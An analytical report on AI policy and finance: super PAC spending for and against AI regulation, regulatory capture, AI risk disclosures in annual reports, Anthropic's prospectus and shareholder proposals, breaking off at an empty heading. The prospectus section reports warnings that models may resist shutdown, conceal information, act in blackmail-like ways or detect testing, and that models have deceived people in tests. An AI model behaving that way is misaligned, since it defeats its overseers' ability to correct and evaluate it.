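The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into the 2024 congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 where they spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. The spending frightened politicians who hadn't yet taken a position on cryptocurrency.

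Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in response. Anthropic gave it $20 million on 12 February 2026, explaining that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose" efforts to mobilise people who understand what is at stake in AI (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*).

Leading the Future says it wants one national framework that creates jobs and helps America beat China, and it calls its opponents "extreme ideological gatekeepers". Public First wants enforceable safeguards and says voters do too. Carson cites polls in which more than 80% of adults want the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security.

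Press reports give very different totals for both networks because they count different things. The table also includes figures from Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, from federal records that Scripps News reviewed, and from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit published after the election.

| Network | Sum | What it counts | Reported by |
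|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50 million | Money from Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and other technology leaders by February 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Money raised in the second half of 2025 | Pigman |
| Leading the Future | Over $70 million | Cash in the bank at the start of 2026 | Fox News |
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Commitments it announced | NDTV Profit |
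| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Spending on the 2026 midterms | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | $80 million | Money raised by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic | Scripps News |
| Public First | Over $63 million | Spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

Leading the Future's $125 million total for 2025 probably includes pledges that donors had not yet paid. If the group had received the full amount that year and had $70 million left at the end of it, it would have spent about $55 million before election year began, roughly what it reportedly spent on the whole campaign. Anthropic's half of Public First's money is about $40 million, twice what it gave in February.

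Separately, Meta announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, both to influence state elections. The planned total of $65 million is more than either network reported spending on the midterms, but Meta may not have spent it all. Focusing on the states makes sense for a company that wants to avoid regulation, because states have passed most AI laws.

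### The Bores primary

The two networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind New York's AI law, lost the race. Think Big spent more than $8 million against him, including $1.1 million by February. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Anthropic employees gave his campaign $168,500.

Supporters of regulation outspent their opponents by almost two to one and still lost. But Think Big attacked Bores over immigration, so the result does not show what voters thought about AI safety. It pointed to his former job at Palantir, which works for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work, and that one of Leading the Future's own donors had co-founded the company.

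Such advertisements can still influence AI policy, because other politicians would know why a group attacked a candidate even if voters never do. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers "into not sticking their necks out".

Leading the Future also lost some of its support as a result of winning. Brockman gave $25 million in 2026 but withdrew a planned second donation of the same size after OpenAI employees objected. His withdrawal is better evidence of the employees' views than of any change in his own. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October and said he wouldn't give again.

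### The November results

In the first count after the November election, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates (85%) had won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). The difference mostly reflects the kinds of races each network chose. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI, and lost several of the riskier races it entered. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both networks largely withdrew from direct support for candidates in the general election, so they had done most of their work in the primaries.

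The worst of those losses was in South Carolina, where Republican senator Darline Graham lost a seat her party had expected to hold. Reports of the money behind Graham also differ:

- Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* counts more than $2 million from American Mission alone.
- NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million for Leading the Future's network.
- Miller and colleagues report $4.8 million from Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network.

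The $2 million is presumably part of the $4.1 million. If the other two sums don't overlap, Graham's allies in the industry spent about $8.9 million.

Public First could point to the election to the House of Wiener and of Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature. But Democrats did well across the country, and many had campaigned against data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. This result covers AI risk in the broad sense, including electricity bills and lost jobs, so it doesn't show that voters were worried about losing control of AI.

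Donations do not guarantee that a politician will support the donors' positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. But the network can lose some allies and still block federal regulation, because a bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto. This makes regulation easier to block than to enact, so each dollar spent on blocking it probably has more effect.

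### Other reasons to give

Donors to these networks have many interests besides AI. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and are also among Fairshake's biggest donors. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to support President Trump. These donors may want lower taxes, lighter rules on cryptocurrency or access to the White House. Only their donations to Leading the Future are clearly connected to AI, and Brockman gave his personally, so it isn't evidence of OpenAI's position.

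Some donors remain anonymous. Super PACs must name their donors, but one of Public First's super PACs reported $50,000 from Public First Action, the network's advocacy arm, which can keep its own donors anonymous. Anthropic announced its gift, but nobody outside Public First Action can say how much of the rest came from people who own shares in Anthropic or its competitors.

The sums are also small relative to the donors' resources. Andreessen Horowitz had more than $35 billion in committed capital in 2024, and $50 million is about 0.14% of that. An investor could easily spend that much to guard against a law that had only a small chance of hurting its portfolio. For Anthropic, the loss of goodwill probably mattered more than the money, because it was opposing allies of an administration that already disliked it.

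### Do companies use safety language to weaken the rules?

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often mean that large firms welcome strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. David Sacks made this charge against Anthropic, describing its strategy as "based on fear-mongering". There is reason for concern because, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, lawmakers who know little about a technology seek advice from the dominant companies, which have their own interests.

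SB 1047 doesn't fit the claim that large AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator portrayed the bill as a way for market leaders to do this, but Transformer found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. Google and Meta fought the bill, although they would have been among the firms it protected. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, accepts that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out rivals. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how accusing companies of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tactic to defeat regulation.

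Researchers are more worried that companies will weaken the rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest, whether too strict or too lax. It draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others. Only four named donations and gifts as important at the time, but that was before the AI super PACs existed. Most didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy.

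Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work could help companies avoid regulation. Companies present their tests of dangerous abilities as rigorous, so lawmakers feel able to rely on voluntary safety policies. The companies also describe the science of testing as too young for detailed laws. They then fund more research, which makes the voluntary system look more credible. Yew and Judge worry that even good tests can become a substitute for binding rules, and they don't claim that the existing tests are flawed.

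OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 fits this description. The company praised the bill's focus on safety but argued for leaving the matter to the federal government. Among its reasons, it cited its own voluntary commitments and the government's new AI Safety Institute.

Anthropic's letter is a harder case. Yew and Judge quote its remark that the young state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". But it comes from a passage on the bill's benefits, in which Anthropic also argued that the law would push companies to develop the science. Overall, Anthropic leaned towards supporting the bill, which it expected to bind "larger entities like Anthropic" and largely spare smaller ones.

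Anthropic had nevertheless helped to soften that bill. After its first letter, legislators dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and greatly reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic still objected to some of the remaining powers and to whistleblower protections that it considered too broad. It therefore used safety arguments both to support having a law and to oppose some of the ways to enforce it.

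A company's support for a rule that binds it is also a weak signal if the company already does what the rule requires. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices made law because complying would cost them little and competitors would have to match them. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 called for safety plans similar to those that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted. But this can't fully explain Anthropic's position, because Google and OpenAI had plans too and opposed SB 1047. That bill would also have required audits and made a company's liability depend partly on the quality of its plan.

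Evidence about how companies influence regulators is still thin. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one route by analysing 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Allowing for length, businesses supplied less evidence in their comments than other commenters did, the opposite of what we would expect if they were overwhelming regulators with technical material. This doesn't rule out influence through private meetings or campaign money.

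The people who spent the most against regulation rarely use safety language. Andreessen attacked it in his 2023 manifesto, and Leading the Future's advertisements often didn't mention AI. Anthropic, which uses such language more than any other large company, paid to elect candidates who want stricter rules. Those candidates may still favour rules that suit Anthropic, but Amodei's November proposal would let the government block a company's models, a much greater power than those Anthropic had objected to in SB 1047.

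## What do annual reports and prospectuses tell investors about AI risk?

AI companies choose which dangers to mention to lawmakers, but securities law limits what they can leave out when they address investors. A listed US company must describe the most significant risks to its business or shares in the "Risk Factors" section of its annual report, the 10-K, and a company going public must do the same in its prospectus. These sections are still a poor guide to what managers fear, mainly because of the legal incentives their writers face.

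### Why companies write risk factors

The duty covers only material risks, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor. Suppose a bank's AI wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people. The bank has to warn shareholders about this only if lawsuits or lost customers could noticeably reduce its profits, because harm to the applicants does not by itself create a duty to disclose.

A company that leaves a material risk out of its filings can face lawsuits. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that shareholders have sued companies for saying too little about the risks of their AI. Warning of something that never happens carries much less legal risk, and if it does happen, the warning makes it harder for investors to claim they were misled. The law is stricter still for prospectuses. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material omission without proving that the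 company acted knowingly or recklessly, which they generally have to prove if they sue over an annual report.

The SEC also punishes companies that exaggerate what they do with AI, a practice known as "AI-washing". Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, repeatedly warned against it. The SEC has fined several companies for such claims, and in 2025 it charged Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, over misleading statements about its AI product. These cases are a small part of the SEC's work, which included 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year. SEC staff also told companies that their next round of reports should define what they mean by AI, back up their claims about it and describe the risks specific to their own business.

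Companies now face more risk when they boast about AI, but still face very little when they warn about it. Warnings could therefore become much more common without any manager becoming more worried. Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Companies wrote more about the risk after the SEC issued guidance, and researchers still disagree about whether the extra text was any more informative.

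### AI in American annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share of companies naming AI among their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%. They collected about 7,000 10-Ks for each reporting year from 2020 to 2024. Their program searched the filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and found more than 110,000 matches in about 50,700 different sentences. They counted a company as mentioning AI risk if one of the terms appeared in its Risk Factors section.

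To test the program, the researchers read 385 matches picked at random. Two had nothing to do with AI, so the researchers estimate with 95% confidence that at least 98.78% of all matches are about AI. The test doesn't detect mentions of AI that the program missed, so the true share of companies discussing AI may be somewhat higher than the program found.

The check also doesn't show that each match describes a risk. When the researchers later read 495 sentences from risk sections closely, they discarded 51 (about 10%) as headings or remarks like "we use AI". Such matches affect the 43% figure only if they were a company's only mentions.

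Almost all of the growth came after 2022. The share of companies with AI in their risk factors rose sevenfold in the next two years, which implies it was about 6% in 2022. The share mentioning AI anywhere in the report grew more slowly over the same period, from 19% to 51%.

In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while 7% did the reverse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the SEC's scrutiny of AI-washing may partly explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that AI can harm companies that don't use it. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that attackers were using AI to make cyberattacks more sophisticated, which is a risk even for companies with no AI of their own.

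For the closer reading, the researchers chose the ten largest US technology firms, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had first mentioned AI in 2024 and only as a risk. Two people labelled each sentence independently. They agreed on 82% to 95.5% of the sentences, depending on the kind of risk. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.60 for competitive risks and 0.75 to 0.82 for the others. The labels are reasonably reliable, though the labellers evidently found it hard to tell competitive risks from ordinary remarks about the market.

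The table gives the average number of sentences per filing on each kind of risk.

| Kind of risk | Ten largest technology firms | Random companies | Companies that mention AI only as a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Competitive | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Harm to society | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Reputational | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The heading "Harm to society" covers risks including discrimination, fraud and faulty software. Nineteen of the 50 companies warned under this heading that AI might lack capability or robustness, meaning it could produce unreliable or wrong results. This was the closest any company came to warning that a system might fail. Another 27 companies fell into the category that combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm, and the researchers' example, from Baker Hughes, concerns cyberattacks. No company warned of AI pursuing its own goals or having dangerous capabilities.

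That zero is more significant for some companies than for others. A gold-royalty business has little reason to discuss loss of control over AI. But the ten technology firms included Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and all four groups had already signed the Seoul commitments on severe AI risks. They told governments that such risks needed a plan, then apparently judged them not material enough to mention to shareholders. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a danger can be serious for the world and still too remote to affect what a reasonable investor would pay for a company's shares.

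The large technology firms also tended to describe harm as coming from outside the company. Meta wrote that it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI. This is a fair description of models that anyone can download, but Meta chose to make its models downloadable.

### AI in British annual reports

Jaworski and Sutton tried to separate real warnings about AI risk from passing mentions in 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 UK listed companies. British company law requires most of these companies to describe their principal risks each year. The Financial Reporting Council, the accounting regulator, asks them to be specific, but its guidance isn't binding.

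A keyword search first picked out 24,189 passages about AI, each with two paragraphs of context on either side. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then read every passage in two stages:

1. It labelled the passage as describing the company's use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier, an actual harm, something vaguer, or nothing to do with AI. A passage counted as a risk only if it attributed some downside to AI.
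2. It sorted the risk passages into ten categories and rated how much concrete information each one contained.

Jaworski and Sutton checked the model's labels against a person's on 474 passages. The model found about 98 of the 101 passages that described a risk from AI (a recall of 0.97), and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks did describe one (a precision of 0.82). It flagged about 120 passages and was wrong about 20 of them, so the raw counts are probably a little too high.

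The human labels used to test the model were also imperfect, because one person assigned them all and then reconsidered every disagreement after seeing the model's answer. This may have increased the agreement between them. The passages came from 15 large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, so the test doesn't measure how well the model labels reports from small companies or earlier years. The model was much less reliable at sorting passages into ten categories. On average, its set of categories for a passage overlapped with the person's by only 0.33, where 1 means identical sets.

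The headline trend is too large for such errors to explain. Years in the table are years of publication.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that mention AI as a risk | 2.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 30.4% | 41.2% |
| Reports with substantive discussion of AI risk | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| Substantive reports as a share of those that mention the risk | 11% | 14% | 18% | 12% | 11% | 10% |

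Some companies published more than one document in a year, but counting companies instead of documents gives nearly the same share for 2025, 41.6%. The share was 66.4% among the 339 reports collected by April 2026, though companies that report early in the year may not be typical.

The British figure of 41% for reports published in 2025 is close to the American figure of 43% for the 2024 reporting year, and the two mostly cover the same period. The match is partly luck, since the British study counted only reports with an actual warning, while the American one counted any report with a keyword in the right section. The similar timing is harder to put down to luck, as warnings in both countries were rare until ChatGPT appeared and common within two annual reports of it.

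The most common warning in British reports in 2025 was of losing out to competitors (27.4% of reports), followed by cyberattacks (25.7%), technical failure (24.2%) and regulation (20.5%). National security was the least common, at 2.7%. The number of reports with warnings about misinformation rose from one in 2020 to 162 in 2025, and the number with warnings about effects on the workforce rose from three to 132.

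None of the ten categories is specifically for loss of control. To check the list, Jaworski and Sutton had a model generate its own labels for 100 risk passages. The model classified 96 of them, and all of its labels fit the existing ten categories. Companies therefore probably write about loss of control very rarely. But the category for technical failure also covers unsafe systems, so it could include an occasional warning about loss of control alongside those about inaccurate chatbots.

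Disclosure of AI risk varied widely with company size and regulation. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from London's Main Market mentioned AI as a risk, compared with 6.4% from AIM, its market for smaller companies. AIM companies also have to describe their principal risks, but they aren't subject to the UK's corporate governance code and several other rules. They are also smaller and have fewer people to write reports, so the gap can't be attributed to regulation alone. Of 20 reports from data infrastructure operators, 11 described using AI, but only two mentioned it as a risk.

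Companies almost never admit in these reports that AI has already caused harm. The model flagged seven reports as containing such an admission, and a manual check confirmed four of them. Over the same years, companies warned in roughly 1,800 reports that AI might cause harm. Some of those companies must have had incidents, but they have little reason to describe them in a document for shareholders.

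### Boilerplate and substance

Jaworski and Sutton illustrate their three ratings with sample sentences, which appear to be invented.

| Rating | Example | What an investor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | Nothing about this company |
| Moderate | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | The kind of risk |
| Substantive | The company has "allocated £5M to bring three high-risk AI systems into conformity" with the EU's AI Act by a stated date | The risk, its extent and the response |

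Real filings are usually less clear-cut. Cognizant, an American IT services company, told shareholders that testing new AI for security, accuracy and bias can be "complex, costly, and potentially impact our profit margins". This warning is more useful than boilerplate because it explains how caution could cost the company money. It would probably still fall short of the British study's top rating, because Cognizant doesn't say how much testing it does or what it spends on it.

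Of the 643 British reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025, 11% were boilerplate by this standard, 78.5% were moderate and 10.4% were substantive. Most companies name a real type of risk but don't explain what they are doing about it, so the common complaint that AI warnings are all boilerplate is a bit unfair.

From 2023 to 2025, the share of reports that mentioned AI risk rose about 4.2-fold, and the share that discussed it substantively rose about 3.6-fold. Warnings became much more common, but the quality of the typical warning barely changed. Jaworski and Sutton stress that the gap between the two shares widened from 2.5 to 36.9 percentage points. That figure makes the trend look worse than it was, because both shares grew at similar rates.

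The 4.3% figure would also be higher under a more generous rating rule. Each report received the most common rating among its risk passages, so a report with one detailed passage and two moderate ones counted as moderate, even though it told shareholders something specific.

Disclosures about AI risk may be vague for several reasons. Boards that have only just begun to manage AI may have nothing specific to report. Others may have details but withhold them, because a precise statement about a weakness can help someone who later sues. Under a new provision of the UK governance code, which applies to financial years starting in 2026, boards should declare whether their most important internal controls worked. That could lead to more specific statements from boards that lacked a reason to write them, but it won't remove the fear of being sued.

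### Anthropic's prospectus

The usual language of risk factors is an awkward fit for a company whose main product might be catastrophically dangerous. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) attempted its own draft of an extinction warning. The State of AI, a commentary site, predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would avoid the subject by recasting it as a risk of regulation, reputational damage and liability. Anthropic had already sent the SEC a confidential draft filing in June. Journalists saw a version in late September, and the public filing followed in October.

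Anthropic mentioned existential risk directly. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes the company's warning that the danger arises without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". Elsewhere, the harms it describes are mostly to Anthropic itself. In a passage Mint quotes, the company says its models may develop faster than its safeguards and lists consequences including intervention by regulators and "reputational harm".

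Several of the warnings concern loss of control in a fairly technical sense:

- Models could show "self-preserving behaviours", which include resisting shutdown, concealing information and acting in ways that resemble blackmail, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.
- Models may notice that someone is testing them. Anthropic says this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".
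- Some abilities may come to light only after release, when they have already caused a serious incident.
- AI that helps to build its successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News reports.
- Anthropic's evidence on how fast AI is speeding up its own research comes largely from "lagging indicators", so the company may learn of an acceleration late.
- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

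These disclosures are much more informative than anything in the 50 American annual reports. Anthropic is especially candid about testing, telling prospective investors that good safety results may not mean what they seem to mean. METR's main reservation about Anthropic's safety claims is the same.

The word "could" in these warnings may be misleading, though. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the passage on blackmail is about advanced future systems and that Anthropic doesn't allege that Claude behaves this way now. But the L.A. Times notes that by September, AI models had already deceived people, created fake identities and broken into government websites during tests. Anthropic has also publicly acknowledged that its technology sometimes gets into other companies' systems. American courts have allowed shareholders to sue over warnings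 that something could happen when it already had.

Thezvi, who read the filing closely, was less impressed by its passages on extinction, which are brief and in the passive voice. Anthropic writes that concerns about existential risk "have been raised" inside and outside the company, which leaves open whether the company shares them. Thezvi also thought that Anthropic treated aligning AI with human intentions mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

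News reports also drew attention to the length of the risk section.

| Prospectus | Pages on risk | Total pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, draft seen in September 2026 | About 80 | 261 (main body) | 31% |
| Anthropic, public filing of October 2026 | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | About 38 | 277 (main body) | 14% |

Anthropic's risk section runs to more than 70,000 words, but much of it covers risks unrelated to catastrophe. These include the loss of key staff, the cost of cooling data centres in a warmer climate, and the possibility that the public comes to see AI models as sentient, which could bring regulation and accusations of "digital slavery". Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The section's length is therefore better evidence of thorough legal work than of alarm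 among Anthropic's managers. SpaceX is a useful comparison because it owns the AI developer xAI and went public a few months earlier under the same law.

### Engagement or legal caution?

Legal caution can't fully explain the document. SpaceX's risk section was less than half as long, even though the company faced the same rules and had its own reasons to be careful, since Elon Musk had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. The Straits Times notes that few if any companies have told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. If the law alone required such a warning, more AI developers would presumably have given one.

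On the other hand, Anthropic could hardly have left the subject out. Its chief executive had published a long essay on the dangers of AI weeks earlier, and Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, had put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. If the prospectus had omitted the risk and a disaster had then wiped out the share price, shareholders suing over the omission would have cited those statements, so the company had a legal reason to repeat the warnings. The prospectus is therefore weak independent evidence that the company was concerned, because a company that had talked about extinction only for effect would have needed the same paragraph.

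Risk warnings can also help sell shares. Anthropic told investors that frontier AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment", and it presents its offering as a step towards reducing the dangers it describes. In The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which has invested in Anthropic, plays down the warnings, saying "people are just reacting to a draft", and praises the company for its "unique set of disclosures". An investor who stood to lose money from those disclosures would probably have been less positive. The $2 trillion valuation Anthropic sought also suggests that it didn't expect the warnings to deter many buyers.

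Anthropic's disclosures about what it might give up are a better test. If the company intended to sacrifice large profits for safety, that would be a material risk to shareholders, and its lawyers would want it spelled out. Anthropic does disclose part of this risk, warning that its founders' control could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders couldn't outvote them.

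But the more specific passages point the other way. Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive", says the returns on it are unclear and doesn't disclose what it costs. It describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. According to thezvi, the company also says it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, the process Amodei had just asked the whole industry to slow. It promises no more on pacing than Amodei did in his September essay. Thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

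This could mean that Anthropic is less willing to make sacrifices than its public statements imply, or that it is as willing as ever but reluctant to frighten buyers. The first reading deserves more weight because the second would be legally risky, for the reason just given. The first also fits the February policy, in which Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone. The prospectus seems to show both engagement and caution. Real concern explains why it mentions extinction at all, while the lawyers had more influence on how much else it includes.

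### What other developers tell investors

Anthropic planned to make public hostility to AI a key risk factor. Gizmodo notes that SpaceX's prospectus didn't focus on this hostility, even though AI was arguably the main source of the future revenue it described. OpenAI would be the best comparison, but its risk factors aren't public because it filed its draft confidentially in June 2026 and then put off its listing.

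The incumbents' annual reports differ even more from Anthropic's. In its 10-K for the year to June 2026, Microsoft says that governments may restrict advanced models on safety grounds, which presents the safety debate as a threat to sales. The ten technology firms' reports for 2024 mention inaccurate AI and misuse by outsiders. Some of this difference is because the 2024 reports came before the incidents that frightened people in 2026.

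Differences between companies' filings also partly reflect materiality. If an AI accident led governments to ban the sale of frontier models, Anthropic would lose nearly all of its income, whereas Microsoft could still sell office software. The same danger can therefore be the most important risk in one company's filing and a minor one in another's, even if their managers hold the same beliefs about AI.

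That defence works less well for the companies that depend most on the AI boom. Anthropic warns that an accident caused by another developer's AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation across the entire industry. That would also hurt Amazon and Google, which are spending heavily on data centres, own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. Their shareholders therefore face many of the risks described in Anthropic's prospectus, and for now they can read about those risks more easily there than in Amazon's and Google's annual reports.

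## Do shareholders press companies on AI safety through their votes?

Investors who think an annual report says too little about AI can ask for more in a shareholder proposal. Between 2024 and 2026, they submitted 50 proposals about AI to American companies, and about nine in ten went to a vote (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026, *The 2026 Proxy Season*). None passed in 2026. The best-known proposals concern broader AI risks, such as misinformation or electricity use, rather than the danger of losing control of AI.

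### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, shareholders who meet certain conditions can make a company include their proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting. This spares them the cost of sending out their own voting materials, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). A proposal rarely binds the company, even if it wins a majority vote.

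The rule also lets companies leave out some proposals, such as those about ordinary business. Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave one out normally asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter, in which the staff agreed not to pursue the company for the omission. Fortune (2024) reports that the SEC ruled against Apple when it tried to keep a proposal about AI and workers off its ballot in early 2024. An investment fund of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, had filed the proposal, and Apple's shareholders voted on it that February.

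The SEC has since withdrawn from this role in stages. Keel, May and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, describe the first two:

- In November 2025, the staff stopped reviewing most requests. If a company declared that it had a reasonable basis for leaving out a proposal, they replied that they didn't object, without checking the reasons.
- In August 2026, they stopped replying at all. Companies must still file their reasons at least 80 days before they file the final proxy statement.
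- In September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the rule because it intrudes into state law, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026).

Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's governing documents would determine which shareholder proposals it must include in its proxy statement. Shareholders without a right to inclusion would have to pay for their own campaigns, which would probably deter most of the small funds and religious orders that file proposals now. Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

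### What shareholders have asked for

The table lists the main AI proposals at seven large companies. Most of the recent results come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The early results at Microsoft and Apple come from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and IBM's come from Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). The campaign group Open MIC estimated the 2024 figures for Meta and Alphabet, which cover only shareholders independent of management. A dash marks a missing detail.

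| Vote | Company | Request | Proponent | Subject | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Alphabet | Disclose more about its algorithms and AI | – | Transparency | – |
| December 2023 | Microsoft | Report on false information from generative AI | Arjuna Capital | Misinformation | 21% |
| February 2024 | Apple | Report on AI's risks to workers | AFL-CIO fund | Labour | 37.5% |
| 2024 | Netflix, Amazon | Disclose more about the use of AI | AFL-CIO | Labour | – |
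| May 2024 | Meta | Same as Microsoft in 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Misinformation | 53.6% of independent holders |
| June 2024 | Alphabet | Same as Microsoft in 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Misinformation | 45.7% of independent holders |
| 2025 | Alphabet | Report on improper use of data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | Data use | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Meta | Same as Alphabet in 2025 | National Legal and Policy Center | Data use | 9.9% |
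| 2025 | Amazon | Explain how it will meet climate targets despite AI's energy use | – | Energy | 20.1% |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | Assess whether customers such as armies misuse its AI and cloud services | 60 shareholders | Human rights | Over 26% |
| April 2026 | IBM | Report on how it removes bias from AI and whether this harms accuracy | – | Bias | 2.4% |
| May 2026 | Amazon | Same climate report | As You Sow and allies | Energy | 18.4% |
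| May 2026 | Amazon | Set up an AI council focused on workers | – | Labour | 0.001% |
| May 2026 | Meta | Same data report | National Legal and Policy Center | Data use | 10.2% |
| May 2026 | Meta | Same climate report | As You Sow and allies | Energy | 6.9% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Same data report | National Legal and Policy Center | Data use | 12.3% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Commission an outside assessment of false information from its AI | Vancity | Misinformation | 9.3% |
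| June 2026 | Alphabet | Same climate report | Trillium and allies | Energy | 7.4% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | United Church of Canada pension plan | Oversight | 3.7% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | Water | 1.5% |

No proposal in the table is about AI safety in the narrow sense. The oversight proposal at Alphabet comes closest, because an AI committee could have examined loss of control, but its text mentioned only responsible development and risks to human rights. Microsoft's 2025 proposal dealt with grave harm, including possible breaches of the laws of war, but it concerned how armies might use Microsoft's products.

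The subjects of the proposals reflect who files them. Religious, union-linked and ethical funds filed six of the ten proposals of all kinds on Alphabet's 2026 ballot, and conservative groups filed the other four. These organisations were already campaigning on labour, climate or free speech, and AI gave them a new reason to raise the same issues.

Even investors who mention extreme risks from AI file proposals about other things. SOC Investment Group, a union coalition, notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI laboratories acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society", but it has filed proposals for 2027 asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle what return they earn on their AI spending. Microsoft's shareholders vote on 8 December 2026 on four proposals, which *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists as climate disclosure, human rights checks, data operations in conflict zones,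 and separating the jobs of chair and chief executive.

Backing for the human rights proposal is growing. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says its 56 filers hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million held by 60 filers a year earlier.

### Founders' extra votes

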